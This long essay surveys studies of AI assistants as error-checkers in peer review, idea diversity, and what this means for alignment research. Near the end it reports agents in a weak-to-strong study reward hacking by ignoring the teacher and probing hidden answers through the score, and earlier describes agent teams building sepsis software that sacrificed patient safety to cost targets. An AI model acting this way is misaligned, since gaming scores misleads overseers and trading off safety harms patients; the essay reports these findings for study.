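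Journals also usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each find 30 percent of the errors independently, together they find about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³), but they will find fewer if they tend to miss the same errors.

Reviewers in computer science may do no better. *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025) covers a talk by Shah, a computer scientist whose team planted an error in each of three papers given to conference reviewers. For the paper with the most blatant error, 54 reviewers made no comment on the section that contained it, 19 thought it was sound, and one wrote that it looked fishy. The article gives a total of 79 reviewers, but these counts add up to 74.

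Telling reviewers what to look for seems to help more than general training. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* checked nine things in each of 119 manuscripts about clinical trials, such as whether the authors had switched the outcome they set out to measure. Ordinary reviewers judged 5.03 of the nine correctly. Since each is either adequate or not, guessing at random would get 4.5 right on average. Early-career researchers who had never reviewed such a manuscript, but had an online checklist and a short training module, got 6.39 right. The ordinary reviewers had not been working from that list, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of a checklist than about experience.

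### What assistants catch

The first tests of assistants were small. In *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah found that GPT-4 detected the planted error in 7 of 13 short papers. The other six papers did not include a complete proof of the false claim, so GPT-4 would have needed outside knowledge to find the flaw. The eight other models they tested found none of the errors.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and used it to look for mistakes in 2,500 published papers from ICLR, NeurIPS (another machine learning conference) and the journal TMLR. The checker first lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text, then reviews its list and drops the doubtful ones. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263. The other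 53, about one in six, were false positives.

All these papers had passed peer review, so more than four confirmed mistakes per paper is good evidence that assistants notice mistakes reviewers let through. How much those mistakes matter is less clear. The researchers considered 86 of the 263 potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader, but they had deliberately sampled papers in which the checker had reported at least one such mistake. Reviewers may also have seen some of the minor errors and not thought them worth mentioning. The people who confirmed the mistakes had built the checker, which could have made them too ready to accept its findings.

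Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers to estimate how much the checker missed. The checker found 60 percent of the planted errors.

The same model did worse in another test. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to create 713 flawed versions of conference papers, each with an error that invalidates a key claim. They then asked five models to rank the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, but its top ten passages included the planted error only 39.1 percent of the time, and its top three only 19.2 percent. The other passages it listed were either false positives or real errors that nobody had planted.

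Bianchi and colleagues and Xi and colleagues both tested GPT-5, so the gap of about 20 percentage points between their results doesn't reflect the model's ability. Bianchi and colleagues' planted errors included miscalculations and wrong citations, while Xi and colleagues filtered out trivial changes. The two tests also used different instructions and scoring.

Zubeldia and colleagues, who measured how far AI reviewers overlook the same errors, also compared how many each reviewer finds. They planted 357 errors in 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 15 in machine learning, ranging from small slips to an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper. Twelve AI reviewers read the altered papers as well as clean copies. The table shows how three leading models did with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with 978 lines of instructions on what to check:

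| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short request, the best and worst models were about 50 percentage points apart in both fields. A claim about what "an assistant" can find is therefore of little use unless it names the model.

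The long instructions mostly helped the weaker models, much as the checklist helped inexperienced human reviewers. Claude Code also improved, and its detection rate rose by more than 30 points in both fields. With the short request, it read each astrophysics paper and replied, but with the long instructions it wrote and ran programs to check the numbers. A student who pastes in a draft and asks whether it has any problems may get only a fraction of the errors the same assistant could find.

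For most of the systems, fewer than 10 percent of the problems they reported in the clean copies were clearly wrong. Objections to the mathematics were wrong much more often. Across the leading systems, 30 percent of these were wrong in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. The figures leave out ambiguous cases, and other models made many of the judgments. Zubeldia and colleagues built one of the systems tested, Skepthical, and used part of it to judge the objections to the mathematics, so that comparison may favour it.

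In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven systems. The number of errors caught ranged from 30, by a commercial tool called Reviewer3, to 71, by a version of GPT-5.5. All eleven systems together caught 93, but running the same model three times didn't find any additional errors.

Litvak did not measure false positives, but systems that caught more errors generally also made more comments. The best system made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each paper. Some of its other comments were probably right, since the original papers also had faults. But if the student with the noise experiment spent five minutes on each of 51 comments, she would need more than four hours for one draft, and she might well start skimming before she reached the important one.

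### Which kinds of error they find

A good assistant now almost certainly finds more slips in a finished text than a typical reviewer does. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found 80 percent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers and 91 percent in the machine learning papers. They didn't test human reviewers, but few people recalculate every percentage in a manuscript they review for free. Bianchi and colleagues' audit also supports this conclusion.

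Citation errors are harder to find, because a reviewer must either know the cited paper or open it. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47 percent of them, while no other system found more than 27 percent. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers, whereas Claude Code could have done so but never did. In machine learning, several systems matched Skepthical without opening the cited papers, apparently because the models had been trained on the literature. If an assistant doesn't flag a reference, that is therefore less reassuring in a specialised field, and the researcher can't easily tell whether the assistant opened the cited paper.

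These tests also cover only slips that leave a trace in the manuscript, which the noise team's misnamed file doesn't.

Of the tests of assistants, Litvak's is the closest to the *BMJ* experiments on faults of method. Its planted errors cover statistics, causal inference and whether a measure captures what it is meant to. The best system found 71 percent of them, more than twice the *BMJ* reviewers' 30 percent, but the papers and errors were different. The *BMJ* reviewers were also writing ordinary reviews, which involve more than looking for errors. That difference in task probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because GPT-5.5 still found over 60 percent of the errors when given Zubeldia and colleagues' short request for an ordinary referee report.

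The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all omissions, which Litvak created by deleting something from a paper. For one of them, Litvak removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked.

Many faults of method appear in a write-up as omissions, such as the noise team's failure to consider the time of day. People aren't good at noticing omissions either, judging by ordinary peer review, which performed close to chance on incomplete trial reports. Knowing how the lab works, such as when the loudspeaker is available, may help a critic find omissions more than careful reading does.

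Almost no one has tested whether assistants or human reviewers can find faults in a study's framing, such as the wrong research question. Bianchi and colleagues instructed their checker to ignore choices of experimental design. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, the adequacy of experiments and questions of interpretation because these seldom have a clear right answer. Framing faults are also hard to plant in an existing paper, because one would have to rewrite it from title to conclusion rather than change a single number. Researchers could instead use old papers whose framing later proved wrong, but a model's training data usually includes the later findings.

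The topics reviewers choose to criticise provide some indirect evidence. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) sorted the weaknesses named in human and AI reviews by topic. Their own AI reviewer concentrated on whether the work was valid, whereas people more often criticised its novelty and clarity. Novelty isn't the same as framing, but judging either requires asking whether the study was worth doing in this form. An assistant that mainly checks whether a paper's claims hold together has less occasion to ask that.

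### Planted errors and errors that survive

A detection rate for planted errors is useful only if those errors resemble the ones researchers make. Teo and colleagues tested their AI reviewer on both kinds. To plant errors, they used a model to map the claims and evidence in 257 conference papers, then created 1,164 altered versions, each with one contradiction at a known distance from the paper's main claims. They counted a contradiction as found if at least one of four reviews mentioned it. The system found more than 70 percent of the contradictions in main claims, and generally a smaller share of those in minor details.

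They then gave it papers that authors had withdrawn because of a real error. It identified the same error in 16 percent of cases, or 26 percent if similar errors also counted. The best of three older systems reached 9 and 18 percent.

Several differences could explain this gap. Planted contradictions can be easy to spot, and human raters thought 34 percent of a sample didn't fit the surrounding sentences. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while the AI reviewer was designed for machine learning. Authors also explained their withdrawals vaguely. One mentioned only a flaw in a numbered lemma, so a review that doubted the lemma's proof did not count as an exact match.

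Errors that survive until publication are also probably harder to see than planted ones, because the authors and anyone who read their drafts have already missed them. If so, any test that uses planted errors overstates how well both human reviewers and assistants find real ones. The figures of 16 and 26 percent are out of date, though, because they come from Claude Sonnet 4, which is several generations old.

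A test's difficulty also depends on its designer. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so Litvak replaced it with a harder set, which partly explains the final score of 71 percent. Litvak also points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. An assistant that misses omissions is still an excellent checker if omissions make up 5 percent of errors, but not if they make up half.

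Bianchi and colleagues' audit avoids this problem because the mistakes it found were real. But an audit can't show what the checker missed in those papers, so they also needed planted errors.

### Assistants in real peer review

Conferences and journals are already adopting AI review, before better tests are available. The AAAI-26 pilot covered 22,977 papers, and Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have arranged to add reports from the commercial tool Refine.ink to their journals' submission process. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink caught 57 of the 100 errors at about $50 per paper, while the best general model caught 71 at 30 cents per paper. But Refine.ink caught more of the errors that the best model missed than any other system did.

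In real review, nobody has a list of the errors in each paper, so these projects can't measure a detection rate. Comparing an AI's verdicts with those of human reviewers isn't a good substitute, because human reviewers often disagree with each other. NeurIPS twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

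For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' original reviewers and others from three AI reviewers. The scientists rated whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On a score combining all three, GPT-5.2 got 60.0 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

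The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews contained nearly nine on average, including small points that would lower a reviewer's score. The AI reviewers also supported each point with quotations, while the human reviewers were writing for editors and authors who could ask about anything unclear. The models may also have seen some of the papers and reviews in training, since both are public.

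Even so, experts judged criticisms of real work, which makes the results more relevant to what a researcher gains from an assistant than any count of planted errors. An AI reviewer raised about 27 percent of the points in a given human review, and a second human reviewer raised about 26 percent. Roughly a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human had made. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from not knowing the subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread over long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerating minor issues. A colleague who works in the subfield would seldom make the first of these mistakes.

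AI reviews also tend to lack variety, and people can manipulate them to get better scores, according to Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

### After the assistant approves

Even if an assistant finds more errors than a colleague would, more errors can remain in the draft if the assistant's approval leads the colleague to read less carefully. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their own system could create this kind of false confidence because it is much better at finding some kinds of error than others.

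Suppose a colleague finds 30 percent of both slips and faults of framing, while an assistant finds 80 percent of slips but only 10 percent of faults of framing, and their misses are unrelated. The table shows what remains in the draft:

| Who checks the draft | Slips missed | Faults of framing missed |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague only | 70% | 70% |
| Assistant and colleague | 14% | 63% |
| Assistant only, because the colleague trusts its approval | 20% | 90% |

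Everyone involved sees the outcome in the last row as progress, because the draft has far fewer visible mistakes than it would have had with the colleague alone and nobody notices the additional framing errors. The figures for framing are guesses, since nobody has measured them well, but the result holds whenever the assistant is worse than the colleague at finding one kind of error and the colleague doesn't know it.

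Researchers have a good reason to check less, because checking takes time. Litvak, for example, carried out a study with Claude's help and used a language model to judge which planted errors each system had caught. An AI agent at first used methods that were too crude for this, which Litvak noticed and corrected. But Litvak then checked only a sample of the results by hand, and admits to some unease about that.

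A system's approval is also weaker evidence that a paper is correct than it seems. In the same test, the best system missed 29 of the 100 errors planted across ten papers. With ten errors planted in each paper, an author who fixed everything the system reported would still have submitted a paper with about three of them.

### The comparison that is missing

Only the experiment in Shah's talk gave people and a model the same planted errors. According to Makkuni, GPT-4 found the blatant error every time, while almost none of the reviewers did. It found the less obvious error only when the researchers directed it to the right section. The experiment used just three papers and a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the later results. Assistants reliably find errors that anyone would recognise once they looked, and reviewers often miss errors mainly because they don't look for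 them.

A proper comparison would give current assistants and experts in the subfield the same instructions and the same manuscripts, which would contain omissions and poor framing as well as small mistakes. It would count false positives and the time needed to deal with them. Some of the experts should first see a report in which an assistant finds nothing wrong, to measure how many fewer errors they find than the other experts.

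Such an experiment would still test reviewers, who see only the manuscript. A test of colleagues would have to start earlier, while drafts are still changing, and involve people who share a lab. The researchers could plant a fault in the procedure, such as a loudspeaker that is available only before noon, and see whether the student's AI assistant or a postdoc in the lab finds it first.

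## Ways of consulting assistants that keep independent criticism

People who think the outcome depends on how researchers consult assistants would have the student consult both her assistant and the postdoc, in a way that keeps their criticism independent. Any such arrangement may have to restore variety of ideas, independence of errors and sincere dissent, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, an assistant that gave ten students ten different explanations of the noise result would restore variety, but all ten explanations could still share an error, such as taking silence to be neutral.

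### Different starting points

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) trace the sameness of models' ideas to two causes. First, separate sessions with one model all start from the same blend of training data, whereas a birdwatcher and a software engineer inventing a fitness product would start from different experiences. Second, each session narrows as it continues, because a model gets stuck on its earlier ideas, as people do. After it has proposed a device that tracks progress, its next ideas tend to track progress too.

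Deng and colleagues tried a remedy for each cause. To spread out the starting points, they gave each session a persona, which is a short description of an imaginary person whose perspective the model should adopt, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. To counter the narrowing, they had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then describe the ideas in full. People and GPT-4o sessions each proposed ten fitness products. A model sorted the products by area of fitness, psychological need and physical form, and Deng and colleagues counted the different combinations among 830 ideas from each group:

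| Source of the ideas | Different combinations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no special instructions | 85 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 152 |
| People, step by step | 184 |
| People, no special instructions | 196 |
| GPT-4o, personas and step by step | 240 |

The 240 combinations came from 83 sessions with 83 different personas, so no single researcher would see that much variety. A persona without the step-by-step instructions made individual sessions narrower. Deng and colleagues do not settle how variety relates to usefulness.

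The need for a remedy seems to be growing. Each idea falls into one category of each of three types, so ten identical ideas would cover three categories. The first ideas from ten people covered about 14 categories, those from ten plain GPT-4o sessions about 9, and those from ten sessions with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol only about 4.

Personas don't always make models' output as diverse as people's. Dong and Yakura gave models personas based on the backgrounds of the people in their metaphor experiment, but the best model reached only about 75 percent of the diversity of people writing without AI. They measured diversity by embeddings, which can give a model a lower score because its style is uniform, and they did not use Deng and colleagues' step-by-step instructions. Either of these differences, or the task, could explain the conflicting results.

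*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* repeated Doshi and Hauser's story task with 97 people, but used plot ideas generated with ten AI personas. The similarity of the stories fell by 0.5 points on a 100-point scale when writers had access to one idea and by 0.4 when they had access to five, whereas Doshi and Hauser had found increases of 0.9 and 0.7. With only about 32 writers in each group, the new estimates are rough, but their margins of error exclude increases as large as the original ones. The plots also came from a newer model, which wrote 31 of them per persona in a single request, making it easier to avoid repetition. The experiment is therefore better evidence that varied suggestions keep stories varied than that personas are the best way to get varied suggestions.

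Adding one sentence to the prompt may also help. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, had three models from 2025 and 2026 write stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. When they told the models to make each answer stand out from others the same task might produce, the average embedding distance rose by 0.04 to 0.06. Automatic quality scores also rose, and the cost increased by only about 10 percent. The best balance of variety, quality and cost came from also having the model first list five broad directions, then write an equal number of answers in each. The student could likewise ask for five broad kinds of explanation before any specific ones. One kind might be a problem with the silent condition.

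All these experiments measured the variety of answers, not whether the personas make independent errors. A model answering as a retired politician still learned statistics from the same texts, so it will probably overlook a missing control under every persona. Researchers could test this by planting errors in a paper and having one model review it under several personas. A sceptical persona doesn't provide sincere dissent either, because the model is only playing devil's advocate.

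### Writing first and answering questions

Researchers can also change when the assistant contributes. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, metaphors stayed varied when people thought of their own first. Two other studies they cite also found that people kept more original ideas if they thought alone before using a model.

The language of the conversation may matter too. Without AI, people writing in English as a second language produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. When AI supplied the ideas, this advantage was no longer detectable. Among people who used AI, those who consulted it in their own language and had their answers translated produced the most varied metaphors. This result is tentative, and only 84 of the 228 people who had that choice took it.

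Writing first should also help keep errors independent, because a suspicion the student wrote down before opening the chat cannot have come from the assistant. But she should not paste it into the chat straight away, because it could steer the assistant, as participants' guesses did in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle. She can compare her notes with the assistant's answer afterwards.

An assistant can also ask questions instead of answering them. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, had 486 people invent new uses for the sensors, screens and other features of cars. Some had no chatbot, and the others used one of four versions of GPT-4.1. Four experts from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas:

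| What the chatbot did | Idea quality | Idea diversity | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the person's idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 41 |
| Asked questions about it | 2.96 | 0.379 | 60 |
| Suggested changes | 2.78 | 0.333 | 58 |
| Chatted without special instructions | 2.70 | 0.378 | 50 |
| No chatbot | 2.68 | 0.343 | 57 |

Having the chatbot rewrite people's ideas produced the best ideas for the least effort, but also the least varied ones. In 18 of 20 sampled conversations, the person accepted the rewritten idea without adding anything. Questions from the chatbot led people further from their original ideas. One participant, who had proposed using car cameras for video calls, turned the idea into a system for detecting threats after the chatbot mentioned that the cameras work in the dark.

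In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students. Questions again led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite did, but the ideas were not more varied than those from several rounds of rewriting, and they were less varied than those from ordinary chat. Ordinary chat did not improve quality in either experiment. Questions are therefore a good compromise between quality and variety, but not the best way to get variety.

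Questions can help correct errors by bringing out facts that nobody has recorded, an advantage that neither experiment measured. An assistant has no information about the loudspeaker, but it can ask when each group's sessions ran, which the student knows. Questions are less useful for faults that the student cannot see either. If she thinks of silence as neutral, she may answer every question about the booth without becoming suspicious.

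### Adding more assistants

Researchers can consult a group of AI agents with different roles at any hour, much as they would consult colleagues in a lab meeting. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested how such groups affect the variety of ideas, using more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. Each group discussed a topic and produced one proposal, and 50 groups worked on every topic in each version of the experiment. The results therefore suggest what would happen if 50 labs each consulted their own panel of agents. The researchers measured diversity by estimating how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contained, and this measure agreed with expert judges in 87 percent of comparisons.

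Groups of agents playing early-career researchers scored 8.08 for the variety of their proposals. Groups playing experts from different disciplines scored only 4.65, though their proposals got somewhat higher quality ratings (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10). Groups led by a senior expert also produced very similar proposals. Seniority alone was not the cause, because when agents talked as equals, those playing senior researchers produced more variety than those playing juniors. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups converged sooner when more of their members could communicate with one another.

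A student who wants opinions from several assistants should collect them separately, before any assistant sees the others' answers. This preserves variety, but copies of the same model can still miss the same things.

Agents might still be useful as critics of one another's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The teams were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team's software than for software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35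 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers. In some teams each programmer had a separate reviewer, in others the programmers reviewed one another, and in others the manager reviewed everyone. They also tried each version with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these closed the gap reliably, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's files, and having the manager write down what safety required. This combination was also the most reliable on a second task, a system that recommends news articles, although for one model it only partly closed the gap.

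The transcripts suggest that review failed for two reasons. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, so they noticed less harm, and they were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. The noise team could fail in the same way if one member checks the script, another checks the statistics, and nobody asks whether the two groups differed in anything besides noise.

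This result may not carry over to reviewing research, because choosing low cost over safety is different from overlooking a mistake, and because all the agents were Claude models. It does suggest that making a person responsible for the whole experiment is better than appointing a devil's advocate, who has to object whether or not anything is wrong. The responsible person has a reason to look for real faults, can act on them, and will be sincere in any objection.

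### One assistant and several people

Of all these studies, the one that comes closest to measuring whether people's errors are more independent than models' errors is Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*. They asked 73 social scientists, 60 of them doctoral students, and 25 models to predict which features of an academic paper go with discussing racial or gender inequality. The features included the field and the estimated share of female authors. Some predictions concerned single features and others concerned pairs. The table shows accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

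| Prediction | Average scientist | Average model | Scientists combined | Models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

When Li and colleagues combined the predictions within each group, the scientists did better than the models on single features, even though the average model was at least as good as the average scientist. The scientists' errors were more varied, so they partly cancelled out. This advantage remained when the two groups were the same size, but it was clearly larger than chance would produce only for race. On pairs of features related to race, the models were so much better individually that they still did better after the predictions were combined.

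The scientists' errors were not fully independent either. The share of female authors was among the best predictors of whether a paper discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 human and AI participants chose it. Most apparently assumed gender would matter only for papers about gender.

Raters who didn't know whether a theory came from a scientist or a model preferred the models' theories, which were longer and more elaborate, but more elaborate theories did not predict better. After seeing the results, the models revised their theories more than the scientists did, but only the scientists revised more when their predictions had been worse. A team that judges theories by how impressive they sound would therefore tend to choose the assistant's, and an assistant's revision is not a reliable sign that it has recognised a mistake.

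Li and colleagues suggest that a team of several people and one strong model may do better than a team of only people, a team of only models, or one person with many models. They have not tested this suggestion, and their study covers a single topic, but it fits the finding that extra models add few independent judgments.

### Who would go to the trouble

Varied ideas mostly benefit the field, but individual researchers have to make the effort, and few will invent a persona before each question to keep their field varied. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, writers got higher ratings only when the AI supplied the idea, so a writer who wanted good ratings would choose the method that makes everyone's metaphors more alike. The rewriting chatbot that Maier and colleagues tested creates the same temptation.

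Developers and institutions could vary the assistant's answers on researchers' behalf. A university that provides an assistant could have it list several broad directions before it answers an open question, or start different labs' sessions from different perspectives. This would add little cost and users would not have to do anything. They would need to know about it, though, because a lab that wants the standard statistical test does not want a deliberately unusual answer.

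The incentives are better for independent checking, because a team that finds its own confound before publication avoids an embarrassing correction. But that benefit is uncertain and comes later, while the assistant's answer is available immediately. Teams are more likely to do the checking if it is short and has a regular time in the lab's weekly schedule.

### A routine for a small team

The following routine starts when the student has her surprising result but has not yet discussed it with anyone. Nobody has tested the routine as a whole, and most of the evidence for its steps comes from other kinds of work.

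| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Before opening the chat, the student writes down her own explanations and every difference she knows of between the groups. | Tested for variety, with metaphors; reasoned for finding errors |
| 2. She gives the assistant the script, data and a detailed checklist, but not her explanations. | Checklists tested on finished papers; withholding explanations is reasoned |
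| 3. She has the assistant question her about the procedure. | Tested with product ideas; reasoned for finding errors |
| 4. She asks for five broad kinds of explanation, then for specific ones within each. | Tested on models writing stories, slogans and uses for objects |
| 5. A colleague gets the procedure and the raw result, without her explanations or the assistant's answers, and writes down his doubts. | Reasoned |
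| 6. They compare the lists and look into every serious objection, even if only one source raised it. | Reasoned |
| 7. A named member who did not run the analysis answers for the whole experiment and can delay submission. | Tested in teams of AI agents; reasoned for people |

The colleague in step 5 must not have seen the assistant's answer or asked an assistant himself. If he reads a confident account of alertness and memory first, he may spend his time improving it. The team should tell him what an assistant is least likely to know or question, such as how they scheduled the sessions, what the room was like, why silence counts as neutral and what they want to conclude. A page of notes and twenty minutes of his time might be enough.

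In the noise experiment, the assistant would probably find the misnamed file in step 2, and its questions in step 3 might reveal that the silent sessions all ran in the afternoon. If the questions didn't reveal this, the postdoc would have another chance to notice. The problem with the booth is the hardest to catch, and the team's best chance is to send the page to the group member who once sat in the booth and hated it, or to somebody from a field that doesn't use booths.

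## What this means for alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, so an alignment researcher who consults an AI assistant may be asking it for advice about itself. The student's assistant, by contrast, plays no part in her experiment on café noise. Alignment research also differs from psychology in other ways that could affect error correction. Some of its claims can't be tested quickly, its few researchers rely on a few families of models, and a mistake that everyone overlooks could do great harm.

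### What is known about their use of assistants

The best available figure covers AI research in general. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, using ratings by the company's own models, that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. The share had been about 1 percent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. AI worked with people on more than 90 percent of the research but ran no part of it fully autonomously.

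In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research, but 12 percent of that used for research AI carried out itself. Assistants may be at least as involved in safety research as in other research, although computing power is only a rough guide to who does the work.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. Kwa noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had, and that others at METR disagreed with the modelling assumptions. Having an assistant check the calculations while colleagues question the assumptions is a sensible way to divide the work, but one note can't show how common this is, or whether a colleague would otherwise have checked the mathematics.

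There appears to be no published survey of how alignment researchers in general use assistants, and no study of whether they now disagree less or catch fewer mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments on how to organise teams of people and AI agents among the work still to do. We therefore largely have to infer how far the findings from other fields apply to alignment research.

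### Claims that experiments can settle

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that making very capable AI safe may take more work than human researchers can finish in time, so AI should do much of it. But people can only rely on AI's work if they have some way to judge it, and Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people do that:

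| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Did a score improve? | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Do experiments, predictions and mathematics support it? | Finding that a model trained on insecure code also misbehaves in other ways |
| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Working out how a future system might become dangerous |

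Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two and worries most about the third, so the lack of a quick test is a problem for only part of the field. In the rest, alignment researchers can check their claims more easily than psychologists can. The student needs forty volunteers and a day's wait to repeat her experiment, whereas someone who studies a small model can often retrain it overnight and examine its internals.

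Assistants can do much of this checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows what a strong check can catch. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a capable model using only a weaker model that makes mistakes as the teacher. A method's score is the share of the accuracy gap it closes between the weak teacher and the capable model trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the model trained on correct answers is right 80 percent of the time, a method that reaches 75 percent scores 0.75.

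Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 total hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The agents also found ways to cheat. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

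The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the results. They then took the agents' two best methods from a set of chat tasks and tried them on mathematics and programming problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

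The agents didn't need to be honest or independent for these checks to work, because testing a method on new data and a new model could show that it failed. The researchers had also chosen the problem because it had one objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

### Claims that people can only argue about

Researchers can't determine from any score in this project whether a small model teaching a larger one is a good stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. If people and small models make different kinds of mistakes, a method that works around the model's mistakes may not work around people's. Researchers have to debate such questions before they have the systems needed to test the answers.

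The same applies when a developer argues that a new model is safe to use. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the section on AI-driven research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. It also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

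Someone could have recalculated every average in the survey without finding either fault. Finding the first meant asking whether the answers were good evidence about the risk, and METR had experience with similar surveys. The second required imagining a different way for the danger to arise. An assistant could have raised both objections, especially if asked what the argument left out. But a researcher who asked only whether the numbers were right could have been told, correctly, that they were.

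Outside critics don't always settle whether a developer's risk assessment is right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other researchers can't fully check METR's reasoning, even with an AI assistant.

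The choice of what to study next is also hard to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. If "matched" means that Claude chose the same step, the increase shows that its choices had become more like the researchers'. An assistant that always agreed with the researchers would score 100 percent but never catch their bad choices.

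In mathematical alignment research, a proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that a formal definition of "agent" captures what makes real systems dangerous.

### Work that is plausible but wrong

Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments will help people judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and test whether an AI can help those people spot the mistakes. If it can, the same kind of help might work on arguments about alignment.

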